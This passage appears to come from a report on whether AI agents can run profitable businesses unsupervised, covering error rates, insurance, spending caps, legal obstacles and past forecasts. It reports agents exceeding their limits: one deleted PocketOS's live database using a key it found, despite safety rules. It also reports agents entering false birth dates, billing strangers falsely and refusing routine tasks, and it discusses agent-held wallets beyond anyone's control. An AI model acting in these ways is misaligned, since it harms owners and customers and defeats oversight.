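The shop breaks even on average when p is 0.5%, or one error every 200 days, and makes money only if errors are rarer than that. If an error cost $49,000, the shop would break even at one error every 980 days. At $493,345, it would break even at one every 27 years.

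Breaking even on average is a weak standard, because the error may come before the shop has saved enough to pay for it. A shop that averages one error every 400 days earns an average of $25 a day. But it has a 39% chance of at least one error in its first 200 days, before it could have saved $10,000. An owner with no reserves might have to close a business that would have been profitable in the long run.

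For that owner, a single error is ruinous. The chance of getting through a year without one is (1 − p)^365. For a 95% chance of survival:

(1 − p)^365 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.014%

That is one ruinous error in about 7,100 days, which is about 36 times as strict as the standard for breaking even. The calculation assumes that every day is equally risky, much as Ord's constant-failure-rate model does for every hour. Real risks probably cluster around events such as a new product, a sale or a journalist's request for free MacBooks.

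### How long a trial would have to run

An agent that has never made a ruinous error may just not have been running for long. By the rule of three, after n days without such an error, one can be 95% confident that the daily error rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from asking how often a bad agent would get lucky. An agent with a daily error rate of p gets through n days without an error with a probability of (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out that error rate with 95% confidence, a clean record must be no more than 5% likely:

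e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

For a daily rate of 0.014%, n is about 21,000 agent-days, which is 58 years for one agent or one year for 58 agents. If the agents make one ruinous error during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the test must run for about 34,000 agent-days.

The last column below gives the highest daily rate of ruinous errors that would still be plausible after each trial if no agent had made one.

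| Trial | Agent-days | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | At most 21 | 13% |
| MMM-Bench, 15 businesses | 48 | 6% |
| Andon Market, first four months | About 120 | 2.5% |
| Prediction Arena on Kalshi | 342 | 0.9% |
| DX Terminal Pro, first set of agents | About 73,600 | 0.004% |

Bottleneck Labs' trial was about a thousand times too short. Only DX Terminal Pro appears long enough, but its 3,505 trading agents were copies of one model, so one flaw or market crash could have hit them all at once. They therefore provided far less evidence than 73,600 independent days would. They could also do little except trade, so the trial couldn't test whether they would give away store credit.

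Like trading records, a long test also goes out of date, because nobody would know whether its results applied to newer models. Running a thousand shops for three weeks would avoid that problem but miss most of what happens in a year, including tax filing and probably the Christmas season. Forecasters are therefore unlikely to get direct proof that any current model meets the 0.014% standard.

### Costs to other people

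An agent's accounts leave out most of the harm it does to strangers. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested sent 2,797 emails, many of them unwanted. If each email took 30 seconds to deal with and the recipients' time was worth $30 an hour, the emails cost them about $700, twice what the agents lost in cash.

False invoices distort the accounts even more. If people had paid a tenth of the $12,431 that the agents billed, the reported result would have improved by $1,243. Refunds would later remove only the revenue from people who noticed and complained, and someone would have to spend time handling those refunds.

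Nobody has a good way to price all of this, but experimenters could at least publish the number of complaints, refunds and disputed payments alongside the profit.

### Agents that lost money or destroyed data

Outside the shops, agents have caused some real losses, though the largest headline figure exaggerates what anyone could have spent.

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to make $1 million, according to ForkLog. Strangers created a meme coin with the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply for free. A user on X then asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all of its meme coins. It later wrote that it had meant to send $4. ForkLog valued the coins at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) put them at about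 $442,000. The recipient sold some of them for about $40,000, the only part of the loss with a confirmed cash value. Blockchain payments are irreversible, so the agent couldn't cancel the transfer the way the happy hour agent had cancelled its orders.

Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it hit a login problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test data. The command erased the live data and the backups in nine seconds. Some rental firms couldn't find bookings for customers arriving to collect their cars. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production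 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but nobody has published what the incident cost. The hosting company, Railway, said it had restored the data.

In the third case, an agent ran up a bill of around $50,000 in under an hour without deleting anything or being tricked. The agent corrected accounts for an unnamed financial company. When it failed to repair a corrupted record, it kept trying, and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software at about $3.30 each. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant.

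These cases became news because something went wrong. Nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did no harm, so the cases show how large a loss can be but not how often to expect one.

### More reliable agents or smaller losses

Some researchers want agents to become much more reliable before they run alone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times. They measured how consistent the models' results were, how well the models handled faults and reworded instructions, and how well they predicted their own errors. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. In a customer service simulation, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

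Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but it would be unacceptable as a manager whose work nobody checks. They point to aviation, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A shop with a 95% chance of surviving the year would average one ruinous error per 171,000 hours or so. The aviation target is almost 6,000 times as strict, which would be excessive for a shop because bankruptcy doesn't usually kill anyone.

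The evidence on harmful errors is more encouraging than the overall reliability scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often, and that severe violations were rare. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the largest losses are growing as people trust AI with more important work. An 80% drop in errors would leave the owner's average loss unchanged if each error cost five times as much.

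The alternative is to accept that agents will fail and limit the losses. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research says that reducing the chance of failure is essential, "but probability is not a guarantee". Hua and colleagues propose an Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents. A third party holds the agent's fee until someone has verified the work. The agent's provider puts up collateral before the agent can handle a customer's money, and an underwriter can agree to reimburse the customer in return for a premium. In a simulation reported in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), underwriting substantially reduced customers' losses, but stronger protection meant more risk for the underwriter or more inconvenience for the merchant. The researchers acknowledge that someone still has to estimate how often agents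 fail.

A spending cap is simpler and makes the standard much easier to meet. If software limits the damage from any error to $500, a shop that earns $50 a day breaks even with one error every ten days instead of one every 200. Ruling out an error rate of 10% a day takes only about 29 error-free agent-days, compared with about 600 for a rate of 0.5%, so MMM-Bench's 48 days would be enough. A $500 cap would also have stopped the accounting agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds.

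The cap works only if the agent cannot get around it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the company had given its agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. It had found a key that let it delete the company's data without confirmation. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, drew the same lesson after a coding agent erased the site's database. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the hosting company restored the site's data within 24 hours. Grigorev then left the agent itself unchanged but added more backups, daily backup tests and protection against deletion.

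A cap on spending also doesn't limit what an agent can promise. The happy hour agent had only about $1,001 in its account, so it couldn't have bought $493,345 of goods, but it could still accept the orders and issue the credit. The software would also have to reject prices below cost, store credit that nobody has paid for, and more than a few emails a day to strangers.

Limited liability covers the remaining loss for the owner. If a company owns the shop and goes bankrupt, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested, leaving aside who is legally responsible for the agent's conduct. But this moves the loss to other people instead of reducing it. Ben would have worthless credit, and a supplier would have an unpaid bill.

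Reversible payments reduce losses if someone notices the mistake in time. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have mattered much less if Pash could have asked a bank to reverse it the next morning. Card payments offer more protection than cryptocurrency, but *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for an agent's mistaken purchases as "murky".

A human approval step can catch errors that a cap would miss, but it makes the business supervised. With a cap set in advance, the business is still unsupervised because nobody approves or corrects individual decisions. Forecasts of profitable unsupervised businesses should therefore allow caps but not approval steps.

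*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sensible rule for supervised businesses, which is to intervene only when intervening costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. If one order in a thousand is a mistake that wastes its whole price, a $2 check (four minutes at $30 an hour) is worthwhile only for orders above $2,000. In the paper's analysis of records from 1,000 real coding tasks, selective controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, the researchers used their own rules to set the dollar amounts, because there is no history yet of insurance claims against agents. Their risk score was also a weak guide, identifying the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

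For a small online shop, limiting losses seems better than requiring very high reliability, because software can enforce the limits and most of the money at risk belongs to the owner. The case for very high reliability is stronger where an error is irreversible or mainly hurts other people. At PocketOS, for example, a spending cap would not have helped drivers whose bookings had disappeared.

### How people compare

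Human businesses fall well short of a 95% survival rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has long found that about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five years. A 20% chance of closing in the first year works out to a daily rate of about 0.06%, more than four times the 0.014% standard. Showing that an agent does no worse than that would take about 4,900 clean agent-days.

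The comparison is too favorable to the agent. Most new businesses close because they run out of customers or money, or because the owner finds something better to do, not because of a single disastrous decision. An agent faces the same commercial risks in addition to the risk of its own strange errors.

Employees also steal. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, estimates that organisations lose about 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. For a shop with Andon Market's takings of about $6,250 a month, that would be roughly $10 a day, the same as one $10,000 error every 1,000 days. The 5% is fraud specialists' opinion rather than a measurement, and it covers much larger organisations. An agent-run shop with human staff could lose money to both employee theft and the agent's errors. The most useful comparison would be how often human shop managers make honest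 $10,000 mistakes, but nobody seems to publish that.

One clear advantage people have over AI agents is that their mistakes are mostly independent. Different shopkeepers may not fall for the same trick, but thousands of copies of a model often will. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of AI deployments, so one flaw could cause losses at many businesses on the same day.

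### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance lets an owner pay a regular premium instead of bearing a rare, ruinous loss. Much of the existing protection against agents' errors is accidental, because older policies don't mention AI and so may cover its mistakes by default. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage".

Insurers are now closing that gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel from a business's general liability policy. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. US regulators had approved over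 80% of such forms by July, according to Trout and colleagues. It is unclear how many insurers use them, and one of the people who wrote the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that they didn't know.

These exclusions could matter a great deal to an agent-run café. If an agent chooses the food, the equipment and the cleaning schedule, an insurer could argue that almost any accident there arose from AI. The exclusions wouldn't have affected the $49,000 of store credit, because general liability insurance doesn't pay for a shop's own bad deals.

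Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Trout and colleagues found standalone policies with limits of up to $50 million, though they describe these policies as expensive and often narrow. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched one for small US businesses that use agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that it can pay for losses when an agent acts without required approval, when someone manipulates it into a bad transaction, or when a repeating task runs up a large bill. The policy seems to cover losses like the $50,000 accounting bill and the MacBook scheme. It is less clear whether it would cover the happy hour, because the agent had the authority to set prices and set them badly. Bacudo gives no price or maximum payout.

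Cowbell also examines how much authority a business gives its agents and how it monitors them, so a shop that sets no caps on its agents may find insurance expensive or unavailable. Trout and colleagues believe that AI insurance policies could pay out billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and set common standards. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, maintains one such standard and has a commercial interest in that outcome.

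The main difficulty with insurance is setting the premium. If an insurer knew that a shop's agent had a 0.014% daily chance of a $10,000 error, the expected cost would be about $513 a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher. But an insurer that had seen 600 agent-days without such an error could rule out only rates above about one error in 200 days. To be safe, it would have to charge around $18,250 a year, which is everything the shop earns.

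## Checking the legal, payment and platform conditions

Even an agent insured against its costliest mistakes may be unable to open a bank account, because it can't pass the identity check. Identity checks, employment law and website bans on bots are non-capability bottlenecks, meaning obstacles that a more capable model would not remove by itself. In late 2026, US law lets an agent make nearly all of a business's decisions, provided that a person or company owns the business and is responsible for it. The owner does most of their part before the business opens, so these rules do little to prevent an agent from running a profitable business unsupervised, but they are a much bigger obstacle to the agent keeping the money.

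### Forming a company and opening an account

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. No US state treats an AI agent as a legal person, so in every field experiment someone else provided the legal standing. Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café before handing it to Mona, PYMNTS reported. Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents checking accounts from Meow, a financial technology company.

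Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a much smaller business with the same division of roles. An agent called Tally has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A person owns the business, gave Tally a prepaid card and set up the accounts, which the site calls "bank-side things an AI legally can't do".

That description is roughly right for the US. Banks there have long had to collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number from anyone who opens a personal account. When a company opens an account, the bank generally has to identify each individual who owns at least a quarter of the company, and one individual who controls or manages it. The federal tax agency also asks for a responsible individual before it gives a company a tax number. Even if an agent makes every decision, the company has to name a human as the person in charge.

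The owner does this once, before the business opens. It is a serious limit only for an agent that keeps starting companies, because each one needs a person willing to put their name to it.

### Birth dates and terms of service

Even after the bank account is open, many websites ask for a birth date or a click to accept their terms. The three models in MMM-Bench handled these requests differently. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to make one up, calling it "a false statement about identity". GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept terms of service, and it asked for human help about once every three hours and 40 minutes.

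Neon seemed the most independent of the three partly because it lied. A company that discovers a false birth date can close the account, and a false statement to a bank could get the owner into serious trouble. Forecasters should count a step as failed if the agent used a false identity to complete it, because otherwise the least honest model will look closest to running a business alone.

Astra was probably more cautious than the law requires. An owner can authorise an agent to accept terms, and those terms then bind the owner, much as if an employee had accepted them. Astra might have made fewer requests if it had been given written permission before launch, for example to accept standard terms for any service under $100.

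Birth dates are harder because, although the owner could supply their own, many websites don't let one person open an account for someone or something else to use. On those sites an honest agent has no correct birth date to enter, however capable it is. Fable and Astra, which are among the most capable models on sale, both stopped at this step, while Neon continued.

### Websites that keep agents out

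Some websites don't allow agents. During the AI Village's first fundraiser, Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot while it was still earning the reputation points it needed to post in relevant forums. Tekofsky also describes the Claude models refusing to tick a box labelled "I am not a robot". They could presumably have ticked it, but the statement would have been false.

Newer agents seem to have little trouble with such tests, and website owners may start using the tests to identify which language model is behind an agent. *CAPTA* (2026) presents a check that does this while looking like an ordinary captcha. The researchers attached it to a weather service and tried 28 combinations of agents and models. When they packaged the service as a skill for agents to load, every combination completed the check without asking its user or raising a security warning. When agents reached a service through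 its programming interface instead, some needed their user's approval.

A website with such a check could block only the agents it doesn't trust, instead of trying to block them all. That would help a business whose agent runs on an approved model, but a large platform could also shut down many businesses at once by banning a popular model. The researchers expect some users and agents to refuse the check or give misleading answers once they know what it is for.

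US courts have begun to consider whether a website can exclude an agent that a customer has authorized. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. A federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling in March 2026, reasoning that a customer's permission to enter an account did not amount to permission from Amazon. Perplexity appealed. If higher courts accept that reasoning, an owner can't give even a well-behaved agent access to a marketplace that prohibits it.

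Platform bans matter more to a young business than the one-time paperwork does. The agents running online businesses were already poor at finding customers, and bans can cut them off from the forums, marketplaces and advertising systems where those customers are. Saul got around one ban by persuading Jeffrey Roberts to post on its behalf, but a business can't depend on strangers to do that every week.

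### Paying for things

Saul also had trouble spending its money. It had $250 in a Meow checking account and $100 on an AgentCard, a virtual Visa card made for agents, but Bottleneck Labs reports that three attempts to pay a testing service $99.50 failed. Saul first created a virtual card through Meow but couldn't retrieve the security code because of a fault in Meow's system. Its AgentCard session had expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a direct bank transfer through Stripe. Saul found the bank behind its Meow account but had no password for it, because the lab had given it only the digital keys that software uses. Finally, it emailed the seller to ask for bank transfer instructions.

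The payment evidently went through in the end. None of these obstacles was a law, and two were partly the lab's fault. By December, all the businesses in MMM-Bench had working accounts and cards, so the basic problem of paying had largely disappeared within five months.

Payment companies are also developing ways for sellers to check that an agent's order is genuine. In 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a person digitally signs a "mandate" that specifies what an agent may buy. The person can sign it in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, so they don't have to be present for the purchase. OpenAI and Stripe developed a rival system that gives the seller a payment token limited to one merchant and amount. Coinbase's x402 lets a website charge software directly in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar), without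 the buyer opening an account.

A mandate that the owner signs in advance works like a spending cap, while one that the owner signs for each purchase is a human approval step. If two businesses used the same protocol in these two ways, only the one with the advance mandate would count as unsupervised.

Limits in the payment system can also be more reliable than instructions to the agent. Tally's kill switch is a file named STOP. According to Tally's website, the file works in the cloud only because the agent obeys it. The $100 balance on the prepaid card limits spending even if the agent ignores its instructions.

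### Contracts and the cost of a bad promise

An agent can already make a binding contract for its owner. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows two computer programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. A federal law from 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

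Whether the action is attributable to the company usually depends on the agent's authority. According to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, Delaware applies the same rule to an AI agent as to a company officer. Actual authority comes from the company's own documents. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe from the company's conduct, so a secret limit on the agent may not protect the owner. When Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, it had no actual authority to hire, but an outsider who had seen Anthropic put it in charge of the shop might still have argued that it had apparent authority.

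In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. D’Souza (2026) recounts in *Principals* that the airline told a tribunal it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", called the argument "remarkable" and made the airline pay. The tribunal was a small-claims body in British Columbia, so its decision doesn't bind other courts, but it followed the ordinary rule that a business is responsible for the information it gives customers.

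A judgment against the chatbot would have been worthless to the customer because the chatbot had no assets. Making an AI legally responsible helps the people it harms only if somebody gives it assets first. The case therefore seems to count against the conclusion of D'Souza, who runs an AI company, that the economy needs AI systems that can take responsibility for themselves.

For forecasting purposes, contract law is barely an obstacle to an AI agent operating a business. But it makes the owner bear the agent's losses, so an owner with much to lose may keep approving decisions long after the agent has become good at making them.

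### Staff and permits

Andon Labs is the formal employer at Andon Market, even though Luna chose the staff. The law requires an employer that can pay wages, withhold tax and answer a complaint, but a company set up just for the shop could meet those requirements too.

Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the labour authorities in Stockholm inspected the café and that it passed. This shows that regulators won't necessarily object to a workplace just because an AI manages it. But it was a single inspection of a café with human owners, so it leaves open whether Swedish law accepts an AI as an employer.

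Whether an agent can get a permit depends heavily on how the issuing office checks identity. Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic ID that Swedish banks issue to individuals. Mona got an outdoor seating permit because the police website for these permits didn't require BankID. If it had, a person would have had to log in.

Mona also weakened its own application by including a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application for revision. Willison considers it unethical to take up officials' and suppliers' time in this way and thinks a human should check any action that affects outsiders. A better model would have asked a barista for a photograph first, which answers part of the objection. But if Willison's rule became law, no business could legally run unsupervised, because almost everything a business does affects outsiders.

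### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws explicitly saying that an AI can't be a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in five other states that June. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging Utah's law, which covers much more than AI.

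The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. No state recognised one before, so the laws mostly rule out future recognition. They don't obviously stop a company from letting an agent run its shop, because the company is the legal person and owns everything.

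Ohio's bill would go much further. An AI system could not own property, bear liability or hold a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The ban on leadership positions could make an arrangement like Luna's illegal if a court decided that a shop manager counts as a leader. An online business might avoid the ban by forming in another state, since US courts normally decide who may manage a company under the law of the state where it was formed.

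The sponsor of Oklahoma's measure wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their software, as Air Canada tried to do. The Regulatory Review's article, by the head of a group concerned with AI consciousness, accepts that aim but objects that these laws are permanent. It suggests an expiry date so that legislators would have to reconsider them.

### Companies without human members

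Some legal scholars think an AI could get around its lack of legal personhood by controlling a company that has no human members. The law professor Shawn Bayern described the best-known method in 2014. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the output of certain software. The person then resigns as the only member, leaving the software in control of a company that owns property.

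The main objection is that LLC laws usually don't let a company continue without members. Under the model law that many states have followed, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. Defenders of the idea have suggested setting up two companies that own each other, so each always has a member. No court seems to have ruled on either version, and a judge might well refuse to recognise an arrangement whose only purpose is to avoid having an owner.

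The states that recognise companies governed by blockchain software haven't settled this either. Those companies still have members, usually the people who hold the companies' digital tokens.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) sets out a more official route, a supervised 30-month trial in which an AI agent would be the legal manager of an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software. They argue that agents will do business whatever the law says, and that without an accountable legal form this activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

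The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) notes that one of the Delaware plan's two proponents would run the trial and the other's company is developing the framework. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill, which needs three-fifths of each house to pass.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would let an agent manage a company, called an AIC, but not own one. Each AIC must have exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware business, and only businesses can apply to join the trial. Profits can go only to the member, who can also close the company at any time and take what is left after paying its debts. An AIC without a member dissolves. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, which prevents two of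 them from owning each other.

Two other provisions would make the AIC less useful to an agent-run shop than the publicity suggests. The trial allows an AIC to deal only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to other companies but not to individual customers. This may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also includes instructions for counterparties on making consumer complaints.

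The protection against debts is also weaker than it looks. The member must keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $10,000 and an AIC with $20,000 in cash takes on a $49,000 debt, about as much as the store credit that Claude Sonnet 4 gave away. The member would have to add at least:

$49,000 + $10,000 − $20,000 = $39,000

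The owner of an ordinary LLC would normally lose only the original $20,000. Elsewhere, the draft makes an AIC solely responsible for its debts, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. If creditors won, an owner would be better protected by forming an ordinary LLC and letting an agent run it, which is roughly what Andon Labs already does. The AIC's main attractions would be a clear legal status for the agent and possible exemptions from state licensing rules.

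Other states could usefully copy the draft's presumption that an agent intended any consequence a sensible person would have foreseen. Under that rule, an owner whose agent billed strangers for work they never ordered, as Qwen did, would find it hard to argue that the agent hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

### Keeping the profit

Every legal route so far ends with a person or an ordinary company receiving the money. An agent could therefore have income of its own only by controlling the money in practice, which cryptocurrency makes possible. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it without giving a name or birth date. For example, the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a meme coin without anyone's approval.

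An agent can spend money using a key stored on a computer, but the person who runs that computer can normally copy the key and spend the money too. Special hardware can hide the key even from the machine's owner, but someone still has to pay for the machine and keep it running. An agent that uses a commercial model also depends on the model's developer, which can close its account. To avoid that, the agent would need to run a model with downloadable weights on rented computers and earn enough to pay the rent.

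US law requires companies that issue dollar stablecoins to be able to freeze them when a court or regulator lawfully orders it. No company can freeze bitcoin, but an agent would probably have to exchange some for dollars to pay an ordinary supplier, and exchanges check their customers' identities. An agent that bought only computing power and other digital services from sellers who accept cryptocurrency could avoid those checks.

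It is unclear who legally owns such a wallet. Since an AI can't own property, a court would probably look for a person behind the agent, such as whoever launched or funded it. That person might be liable for its debts and owe tax on its income, even if they could no longer access the coins. Most people would have little reason to accept those obligations, which may limit how often anyone deliberately gives an agent sole control of its income. The law will be least effective against people who hide their identity, because they have less to fear and so are the most willing to try it.

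### What perfect models would not change

The table shows who would still have to take responsibility for an agent running a business in the US, even if models never made a mistake.

| Step | Who stands behind the agent | Type of obstacle | Would a perfect model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a company | The owner | Operating and owning | No, but the owner does it once |
| Bank account and tax number | A named individual | Operating and owning | No, but the owner does it once |
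| Identity questions on websites | The owner | Operating | No, unless websites change their forms |
| Terms of service | The owner | Operating | Mostly, with permission in advance |
| Bot bans | Nobody can | Operating | No, the platform decides |
| Payments | The account holder | Operating | Yes, within limits set in advance |
| Contracts | The company | Operating | Already possible, though the company bears the losses |
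| Hiring | A company as employer | Operating | No, but the agent can do the managing |
| Permits | The company or a named person | Operating | Only where the office needs no personal ID |
| Keeping the profit | The owner | Owning | No, except through practical control of a wallet |

Bot bans are the hardest operating obstacle for an owner to plan around. Before the business opens, an owner can register the company, sign the mandates and authorise the agent to accept terms, but can't know which platform will later suspend the agent's account. If a person then has to appeal or post on the agent's behalf, they are providing labour rather than supervision, as long as the agent still decides what to say. A forecast should specify whether it allows this kind of help, because a business that sells through other companies' websites will probably need it.

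## Scoring past predictions against results

Experimenters and technology executives have been making forecasts about AI-run businesses since at least 2023, and enough time has passed to check some of them. The forecasters rarely specify how much human help they allow. Predictions that agents would get better at business have mostly come true. No prediction with a future deadline has come true yet, and a person ran the company most often credited with fulfilling one.

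### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires its exact words and date, because reports of the same remark can differ a lot. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Suleyman described an AI that could act as an entrepreneur, inventing, marketing and selling a product for a profit. Mok (2024), in *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor*, quoted Suleyman as "pretty sure" that this would arrive "within the next five years, certainly before the end of the decade". The World Economic Forum (2024) reported the same prediction as "within the next decade", which would move the deadline for scoring it to 2034, about five years later than Suleyman's quoted words imply.

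The scorer then decides what would have made the prediction true, ideally before looking at what happened. The scorer also decides which milestone the prediction concerns: a supervised business, an unsupervised profitable business, or agent-controlled income. For example, a forecast of a billion-dollar company with one employee concerns a supervised business, because the employee is there to make decisions.

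The verdict on each prediction is true, false, open or too vague. A prediction is open if its deadline hasn't passed. It is too vague if people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it came true. A prediction with no deadline can come true but never turn out false, so until it comes true, "too vague" is a fairer verdict than "open".

### Anthropic and AI Digest

In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that there were "clear paths to improvement" for most of the ways its shopkeeper, Claudius, had failed. Some paths involved better prompts and tools, and others relied on more intelligent models.

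By December 2025, at least three of the five kinds of failure Anthropic had described were less common: selling at a loss, giving in to requests for discounts and setting poor prices. The prediction was therefore correct. Anthropic didn't report whether Claudius had become better at spotting a lucrative offer.

The prediction was fairly safe, because Anthropic could help it come true by building the tools itself. It is harder to tell whether more intelligent models also helped, since Anthropic changed the model and the scaffolding together, but some later evidence suggests they did. In *Reality* (2026), a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Backlund said that with the latest Claude Sonnet model, Claudius was better at avoiding prices that were too low. It also divided the work sensibly with Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that had been a disappointment.

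Anthropic's other prediction in June 2025, that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", is too vague to score because almost any outcome would fit it. Luna and Mona were managing human staff within ten months, which could count as a success. But Anthropic's own standard for adoption was that an AI manager should be competitive with a person at a lower cost in some cases, and nobody has compared either agent with a human manager. Luna's inference cost about $6,500 a month, or $78,000 a year, which might well pay for a human shop manager.

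In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that agents were "on the cusp" of new roles such as running a business by themselves, although Claudius and its colleagues still needed "a great deal of human support". A year later, none of the main field experiments has produced an unsupervised business that made a profit after all costs. That might count against the prediction if "cusp" meant a few months, but Anthropic gave no date and warned in the same post that such forecasts were very hard to make.

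AI Digest made a more modest prediction after its 2025 charity fundraiser. Tekofsky described how the agents had worked together to choose a charity, track donations, make memes for one another's accounts and divide up the social media platforms. They had trouble with each task, but AI Digest expected them to "continue getting better at this". Released models don't usually learn from experience, so the prediction only makes sense if it refers to the newer models that AI Digest planned to bring in.

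The 2026 team built a large campaign site together, which would have been far beyond the earlier agents, which could barely share an image. But it also misread the previous year's total and left its best writer posting slogans for other agents. The newer agents were clearly better at building things together, but perhaps no better at planning. That is just enough to count AI Digest's prediction of better teamwork as true. The fall in donations doesn't count against it, because AI Digest didn't predict that the agents would raise more money.

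### Andon Labs, August 2025 to December 2026

Andon Labs has made more checkable statements than anyone else, and its record is good, mainly because it has been cautious. In August 2025 it wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves, and the agents' failure to make a meaningful profit supported this. However, this was a judgement about the present, which is easier to get right than a forecast.

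Andon Labs also planned to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain the agents could resist being tricked. The company seems to have relaxed this for ordinary purchases by the time of the 2026 podcast, in which Backlund described Seymour Cash telling Claudius not to buy something on Amazon and Claudius replying that it had just ordered it. In 2025 a person would have had to approve that purchase.

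In the same podcast, an interviewer asked when people would let agents run businesses to make money, not just for research. Backlund said "it can be done today", for example with an online shop, but added that the chance of success would be very low whether a person or an agent ran it. Backlund called the businesses that agents could run "sloppy". Petersson thought it more interesting to ask when an agent could start a business that provides real value, but neither of them gave a date.

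They had seen their own office agent, Bengt, run a sloppy business. When they told it to make a small sum of money, it immediately joined TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, to profit from the price difference. It also opened a design studio and tried to sell simple graphics for $100 each.

The founders' description held up well over the following months. In Andon Labs' results for *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published in December 2026, agents got 15 businesses online, but ten sold nothing and all 15 lost money. Backlund had also worried about agents sending huge numbers of unwanted emails, as Bottleneck Labs' agents did in September.

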